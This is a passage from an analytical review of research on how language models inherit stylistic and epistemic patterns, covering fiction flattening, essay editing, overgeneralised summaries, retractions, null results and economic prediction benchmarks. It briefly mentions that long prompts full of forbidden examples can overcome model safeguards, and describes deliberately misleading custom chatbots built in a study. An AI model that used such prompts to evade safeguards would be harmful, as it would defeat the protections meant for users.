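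Some of the lost variety may be an improvement. The newer models used fewer names, dates and quantities, and GPT-4o produced very few quotations. A model given only a headline has no source for quotations. One of the older models wrote that the Supreme Court would return from its summer recess without Justice Antonin Scalia, who had died in 2016, more than seven years before the headlines in the study. This detail is specific, as in good journalism, but out of date. Gude and colleagues suggest that developers have trained newer models to avoid such errors, which would also make their prose more general.

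Results for vocabulary depend on whether researchers measure variety within texts or across them. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people use a larger vocabulary than language models and vary their phrases more. But in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, one group of model texts had an MTLD score of 190.83, compared with 97.22 for the human texts. MTLD is roughly the number of words a text runs before repetition lowers its ratio of different words to total words below a set level. Both findings can be true, because a model could avoid repeating words within an essay and still use the same unusual words across many essays.

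### Fiction at successive stages of training

The best evidence on post-training comes from following one model through its stages. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the base version of OLMo with 32 billion parameters and three versions from successive stages of post-training. The first stage trained the model on example answers, the second on preferences between answers, and the third with checkable rewards. Each of the four versions continued 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish.

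The researchers measured how far the topic moved from one sentence to the next. They divided the standard deviation of these jumps by their mean, so a story that lingers on a subject and then changes it abruptly gets a high value. They also used a classifier to label the emotion in each sentence and software to represent style separately from content. These are the results for *The New Yorker*.

| | Human | Base model | Final model |
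|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Post-training made the model's stories more even, more neutral and more alike. Human stories from the three sources differed by up to 17.8 percentage points in how often they expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity. The difference was 3.3 points in the final model's continuations, so they depended little on which kind of fiction the model was continuing.

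The base model also differed from human fiction, with far more conflict and six times as much variation in style. Li and colleagues write that the final model was further from the human level than the base model on all three emotional measures, but by their own figures it was closer on conflict (12.5 points away instead of 27) and on surprise and curiosity (8 instead of 12). The two models were equally far away on neutral sentences.

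This matters because the researchers use the claim to reject another explanation, that post-training removes excess as a good editor would. Their other argument against that explanation is stronger. Professional editors worked on the *New Yorker* stories, but the final model's style was further from those stories than the base model's was.

Variation in style fell most at the first stage, from 6.03 to 0.84, but the researchers also switched from raw text to an instruction at that stage, so the change of prompt may explain part of the drop. The next stage, training on preferences, used the same kind of instruction, and variation fell again, to 0.49. This second drop is better evidence that training on preferences narrows style. The final stage, which used checkable rewards, made little further difference.

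Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the stories felt flat, and they cannot tell which training examples caused the change. On the second question, they cite *Elias in the lighthouse, again?* (2026), in which Sil Hamilton and David Mimno trace the recurring names, settings and professions in model stories to preference data rather than pretraining corpora. If they are right, models inherit these details from text that developers chose for post-training.

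### Changes to people's essays

These habits also affect what people write with a model's help. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Of these 55, 27 used it heavily, and the other 28 had it write less than 40% of the text or none.

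Compared with the essays of people without access to a model, the heavy users' essays contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher in relative terms. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less like their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the other group was with theirs.

The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because people chose how much to use the model. Those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more, and their essays might have been neutral even without it. Another limitation is that a language model judged which side each essay took.

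Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection in a second experiment. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised that year using an expert's comments. Three newer models revised the same first drafts using the same comments. When the students revised their own work, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. The models cut pronouns by 40–60% in a general revision, and by 31–56% even when told to make minimal edits.

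This loss of pronouns also seems to come from post-training. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) found that older base models used pronouns more often than journalists did, but news is a different task from essays, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the decline in pronouns as a loss of first-person argument, although the counts include every pronoun. Other results support this interpretation. People argued more often from personal experience, while essays by heavy users relied more on statistics, logic and expert opinion.

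A reader can examine a specific explanation more easily than a general one. "After my raise I stopped worrying about the rent, and I slept better" describes one case. The reader knows who is making the claim and what changed, and can ask whether anything else changed at the same time. "Research shows that financial security reduces stress" is a consensus claim that covers many more people, but it leaves out the conditions under which the writer saw the effect, and the reader cannot check it without knowing which research it means. A real statistic with a source would be better evidence than the anecdote. But models don't reliably supply sources, and *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* reports that they often remove references when asked to improve a text.

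Models' edits sometimes change a writer's argument. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked to correct only the grammar kept the conclusion but dropped "perhaps" and changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' revisions tended to favour self-driving cars, so a model's influence doesn't always make essays neutral.

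Researchers disagree about how well such editing preserves meaning. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that the complexity of people's online writing varied less after ChatGPT appeared. The timing doesn't prove that ChatGPT was responsible, but the researchers also had models polish and rephrase human texts. They conclude that models reduce variety while preserving meaning.

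Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that meaning changes too, partly because revision greatly changed the essays' sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Embeddings also respond to wording, so a large change could mostly reflect style. Software that compares meanings can also miss a reversal, as Feng and colleagues found with smoking and lung cancer. The student's inverted reason is therefore stronger evidence than the change in embeddings, although one example cannot show how often this happens.

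### The claim that models inevitably inherit narrative

Measurements of grammar and word counts don't show whether models also adopt the way people tell stories. In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) claim that language models "will inevitably inherit" the narrative conventions of their training text. They expect models to cast people as heroes, villains and underdogs, and to steer long conversations towards conflict and resolution.

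Rigby and colleagues reviewed existing research and ran no experiments. They did not measure narrative in a training corpus or in a model's answers, or track whether a conversation turned into a story. Much of the work they cite is about other subjects. One study found that models play villains less convincingly than virtuous characters, which its authors attribute mainly to safety training. Another found that a long prompt full of examples of forbidden behaviour can overcome a model's safeguards. This shows that models imitate the prompt, which is different from inheriting stories from pretraining.

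They also cite Reinhart and colleagues as evidence that models adopt the dense, persuasive style of their training corpus. But Reinhart and colleagues found that the dense style was much stronger after instruction tuning, and concluded that the choice of pretraining text could not fully explain it.

"Inevitably" is therefore too strong. Corpora contain plenty of narrative, and a base model that could not continue a story would predict such text badly. But a model that can tell a story won't necessarily tell one when someone asks about the minimum wage, and post-training can weaken or strengthen the tendency to do so. Rigby and colleagues acknowledge the effect of post-training as a counterargument and call their work a hypothesis paper. They also describe results that would refute their hypothesis, such as no increase in heroes and villains as conversations get longer.

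However, an increase would not show that pretraining was the source, because the user and the earlier replies also shape a long conversation. A more informative test, which they also propose, would be to train one copy of a model on texts with a classic story arc and another on equally long texts without one, then compare the two on unrelated tasks.

Measurements of storytelling in model output have produced mixed results. Milička and colleagues found that most models stayed close to the human texts they were continuing on a dimension that runs from narrative to non-narrative writing, so these models did not turn everything into a story. But this dimension depends on features such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, so it cannot detect a plot that is too neat. According to Li and colleagues, Russell and co-authors (2026) found that model stories explain their themes too much and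 tend to have tidy plots with a single thread. This finding is about fiction, and a model that writes neat plots might still give a complicated answer to a question about economics.

Evidence about human raters is also indirect. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and co-authors, who argue that annotators systematically prefer familiar text and that this preference makes models less varied. A tidy causal story may well be more familiar than an account with several partial causes, but familiarity and tidiness are different. In a study that Rigby and colleagues describe, physicians compared ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions about endometriosis with answers by other physicians. They chose ChatGPT's answer as the most relevant in 63.3% of cases, although at least one expert rated 26.7% of its answers as potentially dangerous. Evidently, raters can favor a risky answer because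 it is well presented, but the answers differed in much more than whether they told a story.

A direct experiment would use pairs of explanations that are equally accurate, long and well written. In the tidy one, a café closes because the minimum wage rose, and the owner finds other work. In the messy one, the wage increase, a higher rent and the owner's age all contribute, and nobody knows how much each mattered. To make both equally accurate, researchers would have to invent the cases and decide the true causes themselves, making tidy cases as common as messy ones. They could then ask people which explanation they prefer, and measure the probability that a base model and its instruction-tuned version assign to each. If the base model already gave the tidy story a higher probability when the facts were messy, pretraining would be the likely source of the preference. If only the instruction-tuned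 model did, and the people surveyed shared the preference, post-training would be the more likely source.

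## Comparisons of model claims with the scientific record

Researchers can measure the style of a model's answer without knowing whether it is right. To judge its content, they need something to compare it with, such as a list of established facts or the paper the model is summarising.

### Common falsehoods and model size

*TruthfulQA*, the 2021 benchmark that introduced the term "imitative falsehood", compares answers with established facts. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that they expected some people to get wrong, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested a first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and removed the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

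The best-performing model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access did so for 94%. The scoring is lenient because it counts "No comment" as true. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models were generally less truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

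Part of this trend could come from the method. The first batch of questions targets the weaknesses of the largest GPT-3, and small models avoid many falsehoods by giving answers with almost no information. But the trend also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, which was not used to choose the questions, and in a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot give a vague answer. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure. Imitation is therefore a good explanation for the trend in these early models.

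The trend does not hold for all language models. Systems released soon afterwards, such as OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was post-trained on human preferences, did better but remained well below the human score. High scores from newer models would be hard to interpret, because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021 and may be in the models' training text.

A truth score also misses most inherited patterns. *TruthfulQA*'s rules would count "It depends, and economists disagree" as a truthful answer to whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, even from a model that cannot say what it depends on. A claim can also count as truthful when it omits the conditions under which it holds.

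### Broader claims in summaries

Comparing a summary with its source is a better way to find conditions that the summary left out. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources, which were 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion.

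- **Generic claims** describe a whole category without a quantity. "Patients benefit from the drug" is generic, but "60% of patients benefit from the drug" is not.
- **Present-tense claims** extend a result beyond the people studied, as when "the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain".
- **Recommendations** tell people what to do, as when "patients benefited" becomes "doctors should prescribe the drug".

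The table compares the odds of a broad conclusion in each model's summaries with the odds in the original abstracts. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Odds of a broad conclusion (original abstracts = 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.6* |
| Llama 2 | 2.6* |
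| Claude 2 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 9.0* |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 2.4* |
| Llama 3.3 | 39* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek | 3.2* |

According to the paper's abstract, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. These percentages come from subtracting the number of original texts with a broad conclusion from the number of summaries with one. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, which gives 45%. When the prompt told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 65 to 80.

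Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries with those that experts had written of the same 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06–7.70). The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' would have, just over twice as many. The comparison included only models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

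A broad conclusion can also be correct. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a generic, present-tense claim that needs no quantity. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether summaries were faithful to their sources but did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims.

The models had the source text in the prompt, so a lack of information does not explain why they broadened the claims. They may have learned to do this from their training text. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical ones. A model that has learned how scientists usually write abstracts could draw a broad conclusion from a clinical trial even when the original report did not.

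But the corpus is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The odds ratios range from 0.9 to 39, and it would be surprising if differences in training text alone produced such a range. At a randomness setting of zero, where a model always chooses the most probable next piece of text, the odds of a broad conclusion were also 76% lower than at a more typical setting. If the models were just falling back on the most common phrasing, one would expect higher odds at zero. The study cannot separate the effect of the corpus from that of assistant training, because it tested ten assistants and no base models.

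### How people and models rate general claims

Overgeneralised summaries do less harm if readers supply the missing limits themselves. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested this with 192 laypeople, 240 people with advanced degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each person rated 18 research conclusions on a scale from 1 to 5. Some were generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), some were in the past tense, and some contained a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The table shows how the other groups' ratings of the generic claims differed from laypeople's.

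| Group | How widely the claim applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Scientists in the relevant fields read the claims most narrowly, and the models rated them as broader and more credible than even laypeople did. So a scientist may write "statins reduce" with limits in mind that lay readers and models don't apply.

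The participants also chose the wording they thought best for a statistically significant result of medium size. Most who gave a preference chose "this study suggests", and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, often because it was clear and confident. DeepSeek did so in only 4%, so not all models show a strong preference for generics.

The analysis treated each model's 50 responses as if they came from 50 participants, although repeated chats with one model are more like one person answering many times. Some high ratings may also be reasonable, because DeepSeek often cited other research that supported a claim. Peters and colleagues suggest that, to reduce misinformation, developers may have trained models to trust scientific sources, but they did not test this.

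### Models as consensus machines

A model's reliance on scientific sources can be an advantage. In The Climate Brink's *Consensus machines* (2025), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather argues that language models tend to give mainstream answers, which could bring a divided public back to shared facts. Pretraining makes common and consistent answers more probable, post-training selects the answers people prefer, and web search adds current sources. Search engine users can pick whichever pages suit them, while a chatbot usually gives one answer.

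Hausfather's main example is Grok, the chatbot built into X. Its developer, xAI, has tried to steer its politics, yet he finds it surprisingly accurate on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and he notes that people have to try hard to make models cast doubt on such subjects. He offers observations rather than measurements, but some expert ratings support him. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked ChatGPT 5.1 whether gravitational waves exist, and it answered that experiments had confirmed them. The two physicists on the team rated the full answer 7 and 9 out of 10. The team is far more critical of language models than Hausfather is, but it also expects mostly mainstream answers to technical questions, because mainstream science dominates the online material about them.

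Hausfather defines a model's "consensus" as the answers its training makes most likely, not a vote of experts. The two match when experts agree and most of the text on the subject follows them, but they did not match for GPT-3 and the broken mirror. Agreement with experts also does not show that a model has weighed the evidence.

Wording also affects the ratings. The physicists said we don't yet know whether a deeper law of physics explains the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. ChatGPT said the same but added that the constant was likely to follow from a deeper theory. One physicist rated ChatGPT's answer 10 and the other rated it 6.

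### Retracted articles

When a journal retracts an article, it publishes a notice, but the original remains in archives and other papers may go on citing it favourably. A model that follows most of its training text could easily repeat the article's claims despite the retraction.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. He chose articles that had attracted a lot of attention on social media, to give the models the best chance of having learned about the retractions. All were retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web.

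| Model | Described as retracted | Described as not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 18% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 12% | 88% |

The models had learned something about retractions. All three recognised the same 14 articles as retracted, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have agreed on less than one. In a comparison set of 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted, they claimed a retraction in only about 0.1% of their usable answers. But even when they correctly identified a retraction, they usually gave the wrong reason. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to data fabrication, which the journal's notice did not mention.

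The instruction to answer "from its title and abstract" may have made the models look worse than they are. Many replied that the text supplied gave no sign of a retraction. A model could follow this instruction correctly without using what it had learned in training. A better test would be to give only the title and ask what happened to the article. A chatbot with web access could find the answer by searching, so Thelwall's results apply mainly to models that people run offline.

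### Weighing conflicting studies

Recognising a retraction requires knowing only one fact, but most weak studies are never retracted, so identifying them takes judgement. Experts make these judgements in systematic reviews, which collect the studies on a question and give less weight to poor ones. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 25 models the studies behind 100 medical reviews and compared the models' conclusions with the experts'.

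The models' answers were overconfident, and none of the models was properly sceptical of low-quality findings. Larger models and models with built-in reasoning were not consistently better, and extra training on medical knowledge reduced accuracy. Because the models received the same studies as the experts, gaps in their knowledge of the literature cannot explain the results. The results are consistent with the models having learned to report findings without learning to discount them. For example, a reviewer might discount a trial because the patients knew which treatment they were getting, while the trial's abstract presents the result without that reservation.

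Model claims are harder to compare with the scientific record when experts disagree. For example, physicists have argued for four decades about why some copper-based materials, called cuprates, conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) asked six systems 67 questions about these materials. A panel of 12 experts wrote the questions, and panel members marked the answers without knowing which system produced them. Four systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5, used their training and the web, while the other two drew on a library of 1,726 experimental papers.

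The experts found the systems surprisingly competent, especially on questions with a definite numerical answer, but found that they presented speculation as accepted consensus. Guo and colleagues presume that unvetted web pages in the training data caused this. Restricting a system to the library helped. Google's NotebookLM, which used the library, gave more balanced and better supported answers than the four web-based systems.

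Even with good sources, the systems missed relevant evidence. They cited early evidence for one kind of electron pairing without mentioning later work that had revised it, although the later papers were in the library. Another question was about a quantum critical point, a proposed change of state in cuprates. The experts expected ten kinds of evidence, but the best answers covered only a few, partly because some relevant papers never use the term "quantum critical point". The systems mostly matched words, whereas a physicist would know that the experiments in those papers bear on the question.

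The comparison is not entirely even. NotebookLM had special instructions to present different points of view, which probably improved its marks for balance. The sample prompt also asked for a concise answer, which would have made it hard to cover all ten kinds of evidence. The answers date from December 2024. Some panel members have since noticed that newer models handle text better, but nobody has repeated the evaluation.

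Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, had more success with superconductivity by giving a model a narrower task than saying what physicists believe. The model scored each of about 18,000 highly cited papers from 0 to 5 for its support for nine proposed mechanisms, and ordinary software then counted the scores by material and year. The 5,446 papers that supported at least one mechanism supported 1.79 on average.

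The results matched much of what specialists already believe. Papers on cuprates tended to favour an explanation based on magnetic fluctuations, while the discovery of superconductivity in magnesium diboride strengthened the older theory based on crystal vibrations. A count of papers can show such disagreement, which a single chatbot answer tends to hide.

Cheng and colleagues' model relied heavily on specialists, who settled the list of mechanisms and wrote 25 worked examples. There is also no correct distribution of opinion to check the result against. On a sample of 50 papers, the scores changed little when the researchers reworded the prompt and changed most when they switched to a different model. A count of papers measures what physicists have argued for, which can differ from what the evidence supports, since a weak argument in many papers counts for more than a decisive experiment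 in one.

### What scientists do not write down

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, argue that scientists often decide what to take seriously in conversation, within small groups of specialists. Their example is a fringe paper in gravitational-wave physics. In a 2014 study, physicists explained why they had chosen to ignore it, and their reasons rested largely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working in a field and seldom put into words. If nobody writes a rebuttal, the fringe paper may be the only text on the subject. Collins and Thorne conclude that language models are least reliable about new science, before a written consensus exists.

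In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle, but about a year later language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute this to people having written about the altered puzzle in the meantime, or to developers having corrected the answer by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They expect the same to happen with a new version of their own. Their explanation is hard to test this way because better reasoning would also lead to correct answers. A fairer test would compare older and newer models on unpublished versions of the puzzle.

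In the experiment on fringe physics, Collins and colleagues showed what can happen when a model draws on papers that specialists would ignore. They took ten papers on the fine structure constant and ten on gravitational waves from viXra, an online archive of alternative science, and built a custom version of ChatGPT around each set. They uploaded the papers without retraining the model, and instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject.

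The altered versions gave long, fluent answers that the physicists considered badly wrong. One question was whether the fine structure constant can be derived from the best way of packing objects together. The standard ChatGPT replied that there was no theoretical basis for this, and the two physicists gave its answer 7 and 8 out of 10. The altered version replied that it could be derived this way, and both physicists gave its answer 0.

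This shows how easily somebody could build a misleading science chatbot, but it is weak evidence about tacit knowledge. The altered versions were following their instructions, and a physicist with the same instructions could have written much the same answers. To test whether a model can recognise fringe work, researchers would have to mix such papers with mainstream ones without hinting at which to trust.

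Another of their prompts comes closer to such a test. They told a group of models that LIGO, an observatory for gravitational waves, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses circling a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked for a journal article about it. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed the error. None noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO to identify. However, the mass limit is in textbooks, so the models did not need unwritten knowledge to spot that error. The request to write up the finding may also have discouraged them from questioning it.

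### Studies that nobody publishes

Like conversations, many studies that find nothing are missing from the written record of science because scientists never publish them. This is known as publication bias or the file-drawer problem.

Suppose 20 teams test a treatment that has no effect. Each compares 100 treated people with 100 untreated ones and calls the result significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. On average, one of the 20 teams will get a significant result by luck. If journals publish only significant results, that team's study is published and the other 19 are not. The published difference must be at least 0.28 standard deviations to be significant, and on average it will be about 0.33, although the true effect is zero. A reader who had all 20 studies could average the results and get a figure close to zero.

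Suppose the same thing happens with 100 useless treatments. About 64 of them will have at least one published study, and all of those studies will report an effect. A model that learned this literature perfectly would wrongly state that all 64 have an effect.

In *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), this problem is the basis of a warning about "AI scientist" systems, which search the literature, propose hypotheses and evaluate them automatically. The paper defines a "null result gap" for the published hypotheses in a field:

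Δ = share presented as successful − share that are true

For the useless treatments, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that publications present 92% of hypotheses as successful. About 36% of 100 psychology studies replicated in one project, so the estimated gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. These estimates are rough, partly because replication is an imperfect measure of truth. For example, a true effect can fail to replicate if the second study is too small.

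Chauhan then argues that each step of an automated system makes the distortion worse. A search is more likely to find positive results, because authors often leave negative ones out of titles and abstracts. A model turns the results into a confident story, and an automated reviewer favors confidence. The paper assigns the three steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined factor of 2.18. These numbers are assumptions based loosely on other research, including Peters and Chin-Yee's, and nobody has measured them in a working system. The errors could plausibly compound, but the figure of 2.18 should carry little weight.

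The literature also contains corrections. One of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A system that searched only the early papers would find consistent support for the idea, but a large multi-laboratory replication found little. A model trained on both the early papers and the replication could report that the replication failed. Peters and colleagues note that scientists learn to allow for publication bias when they combine studies, but that models may not.

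*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models neglect null results. The researchers extracted the questions behind recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 models propose hypotheses without seeing the preprints' own. Then 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated the models' ideas.

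The abstract states that no model "spontaneously proposes null hypotheses", meaning claims that there is no effect, difference or relationship. The main text makes the weaker claim that every model proposed them less often than people, who themselves did so infrequently. Even systems that searched the web rarely proposed them. The researchers counted null hypotheses with an automated classifier rather than having the scientists identify them.

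Bao and colleagues consider the file drawer the simplest explanation, since training text contains few null results. That would also fit models' poor predictions of null effects in economics. But the comparison with people is not quite fair, because the models were given only the question, while the researchers wrote their preprints after they had the results. Some of the researchers' null hypotheses may therefore describe what they had already found. Asking for a hypothesis also encourages a positive claim, and post-training that rewards interesting answers could have the same effect as a biased corpus.

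The scientists' ratings suggest another limit, since they rated the models' ideas lowest in social science for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Bao and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reproduce the most common pattern has little to reproduce in a field without a settled view. This applies Hausfather's argument to the opposite case, although social scientists may also rate ideas more strictly.

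If scientists rely on models that neglect null results, the published record could become more one-sided. Bao and colleagues looked for this effect in about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, especially in medicine, where AI use was greater. They attribute the rise to language models. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but they did not compare otherwise similar papers written with and without a model, and other changes in medical publishing after the pandemic could have contributed.

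## Tests that change the setting or the evidence

A model can match the published record just by repeating it. To test whether it has learned more than the usual account, researchers can change the conditions and see whether its answer changes too. For example, its answer about the one-employer town should change when rival firms open there.

Researchers can also keep the setting the same and supply evidence against the usual account. For example, the usual advice for a wilting tomato plant is to water it, but a measurement may show that the soil is already soaked. Like a change of setting, this test is not conclusive, because it may be right to ignore a surprising measurement if the instrument is unreliable.

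### Economic findings in different settings

Lee and colleagues built *EconCausal* (revised 2026) from working papers of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, dated 1991 to 2025, that later appeared in one of eight leading economics and finance journals. A language model extracted causal findings from each paper three times, and the researchers kept those it found at least twice. Three other models then scored the findings for accuracy, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 27.3%.

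This left 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. Each finding lists a treatment, an outcome, a short description of the setting, and whether the effect was positive, negative, not statistically significant, or mixed. Three economics professors reviewed 206 findings and approved 86.6% of those that had passed the filter. The problems they found rarely involved the recorded direction of the effect.

There are three tasks.

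- **Predicting a result.** The model is given the setting, the treatment and the outcome, and chooses one of the four results. There are 1,807 questions.
- **Predicting a result from a related study.** The model is also given a finding about the same or a comparable relation in another setting. In one of the 415 pairs, it learns that higher subsidies increased the take-up of insurance in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, and has to predict their effect on an American insurance exchange.
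- **Predicting a result from a false finding.** The question is the same, but the researchers replace the result of the related study with each of the three wrong ones in turn, without telling the model. This gives 1,245 questions.

On the second task, the 19 models averaged 74.75%. A program that always copied the related study's result would have scored 70.12%, because the two studies agree in 291 of the 415 pairs. On the other 124, the models averaged only 44.27%. To see how much the related study influenced the models, Lee and colleagues also asked the questions without it and with an unrelated finding in its place.

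| Information about other studies | Accuracy where the two studies agree | Accuracy where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| An unrelated finding | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| The related finding | 87.7% | 44.3% |

The related finding raised accuracy where it applied and lowered it elsewhere. Where the studies differed, the models repeated the known result about as often as they gave the right one. An unrelated finding lowered accuracy by about four points in both groups, so distraction by extra text explains only part of the drop caused by the related finding.

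Still, the fall from 74.75% to 44.27% overstates the influence of the related study, because the models found these 124 questions difficult even without it. In 74 of the pairs, at least one study reported a mixed effect or no significant effect, and models are bad at predicting both. In the other 50, one study found a positive effect and the other a negative one. Showing the models the related finding reduced their accuracy on these 50 by 17.3 points.

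Relying on a related study that is right 70% of the time is reasonable, but a good forecaster would combine it with what the new setting suggests and should then do better than without the study. The models averaged 75.1% without the related finding and 74.75% with it, so genuine evidence did not improve their average.

The models also made little use of the setting. On 273 of the findings, they were right 68.0% of the time when given only the treatment and the outcome, and 73.6% when also given a description of the setting. Most of their accuracy could therefore have come from having learned the usual direction of an effect. Descriptions up to three times as long raised accuracy on the second task by less than a point, which suggests that the shorter ones had not left out anything important.

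Averaged over the tasks, the models identified 77.6% of positive effects and 64.0% of negative ones, but only 19.16% of null effects. This fits the shortage of null results in published research and the tendency of models to seldom propose them. But a study can be too small to detect a real effect, so even perfect knowledge of the mechanism would not always give the right label.

More reasoning did not reliably help. In tests on 100 questions, GPT-5 improved when its reasoning effort was raised from minimal to low. Beyond that, extra reasoning by GPT-5 and Claude Haiku reduced accuracy on the false-finding task by an average of 9.7 points, because the models adopted the false result more often.

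Lee and colleagues also gave three economists ten questions from each task. The table compares the economists' results with the average on the same questions for the closed models, which are not available to download.

| Task | Economists | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a result, economics | 35.6% | 55.8% |
| Predicting a result, finance | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| With a related study, all pairs | 70.0% | 68.9% |
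| With a related study, results differ | 47.2% | 36.3% |
| With a false finding | 23.3% | 50.3% |

The economists did clearly better only where the two studies differed, the case that most requires judgement about the setting. But each of these figures rests on 30 answers or fewer, many questions were outside the economists' own fields, and two of the three helped write the paper. Their low score with false findings may only show that they believed the question's description of a published study.

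### Remembered papers and published results

The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table shows some models' accuracy on the 124 pairs where the studies differ. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the models saw the setting, treatment and outcome of 68 findings and had to name the paper's title, an author and the journal.

| Model | Accuracy where the studies differ | Papers identified |
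|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.1% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.5% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.7% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score shows that not all language models fail on these questions. But Gemini also recognised far more of the papers than any other model, so it may have remembered some of the results. Across all 19 models, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.84. This does not prove that memory produced the high scores, because more capable models usually both remember more and reason better.

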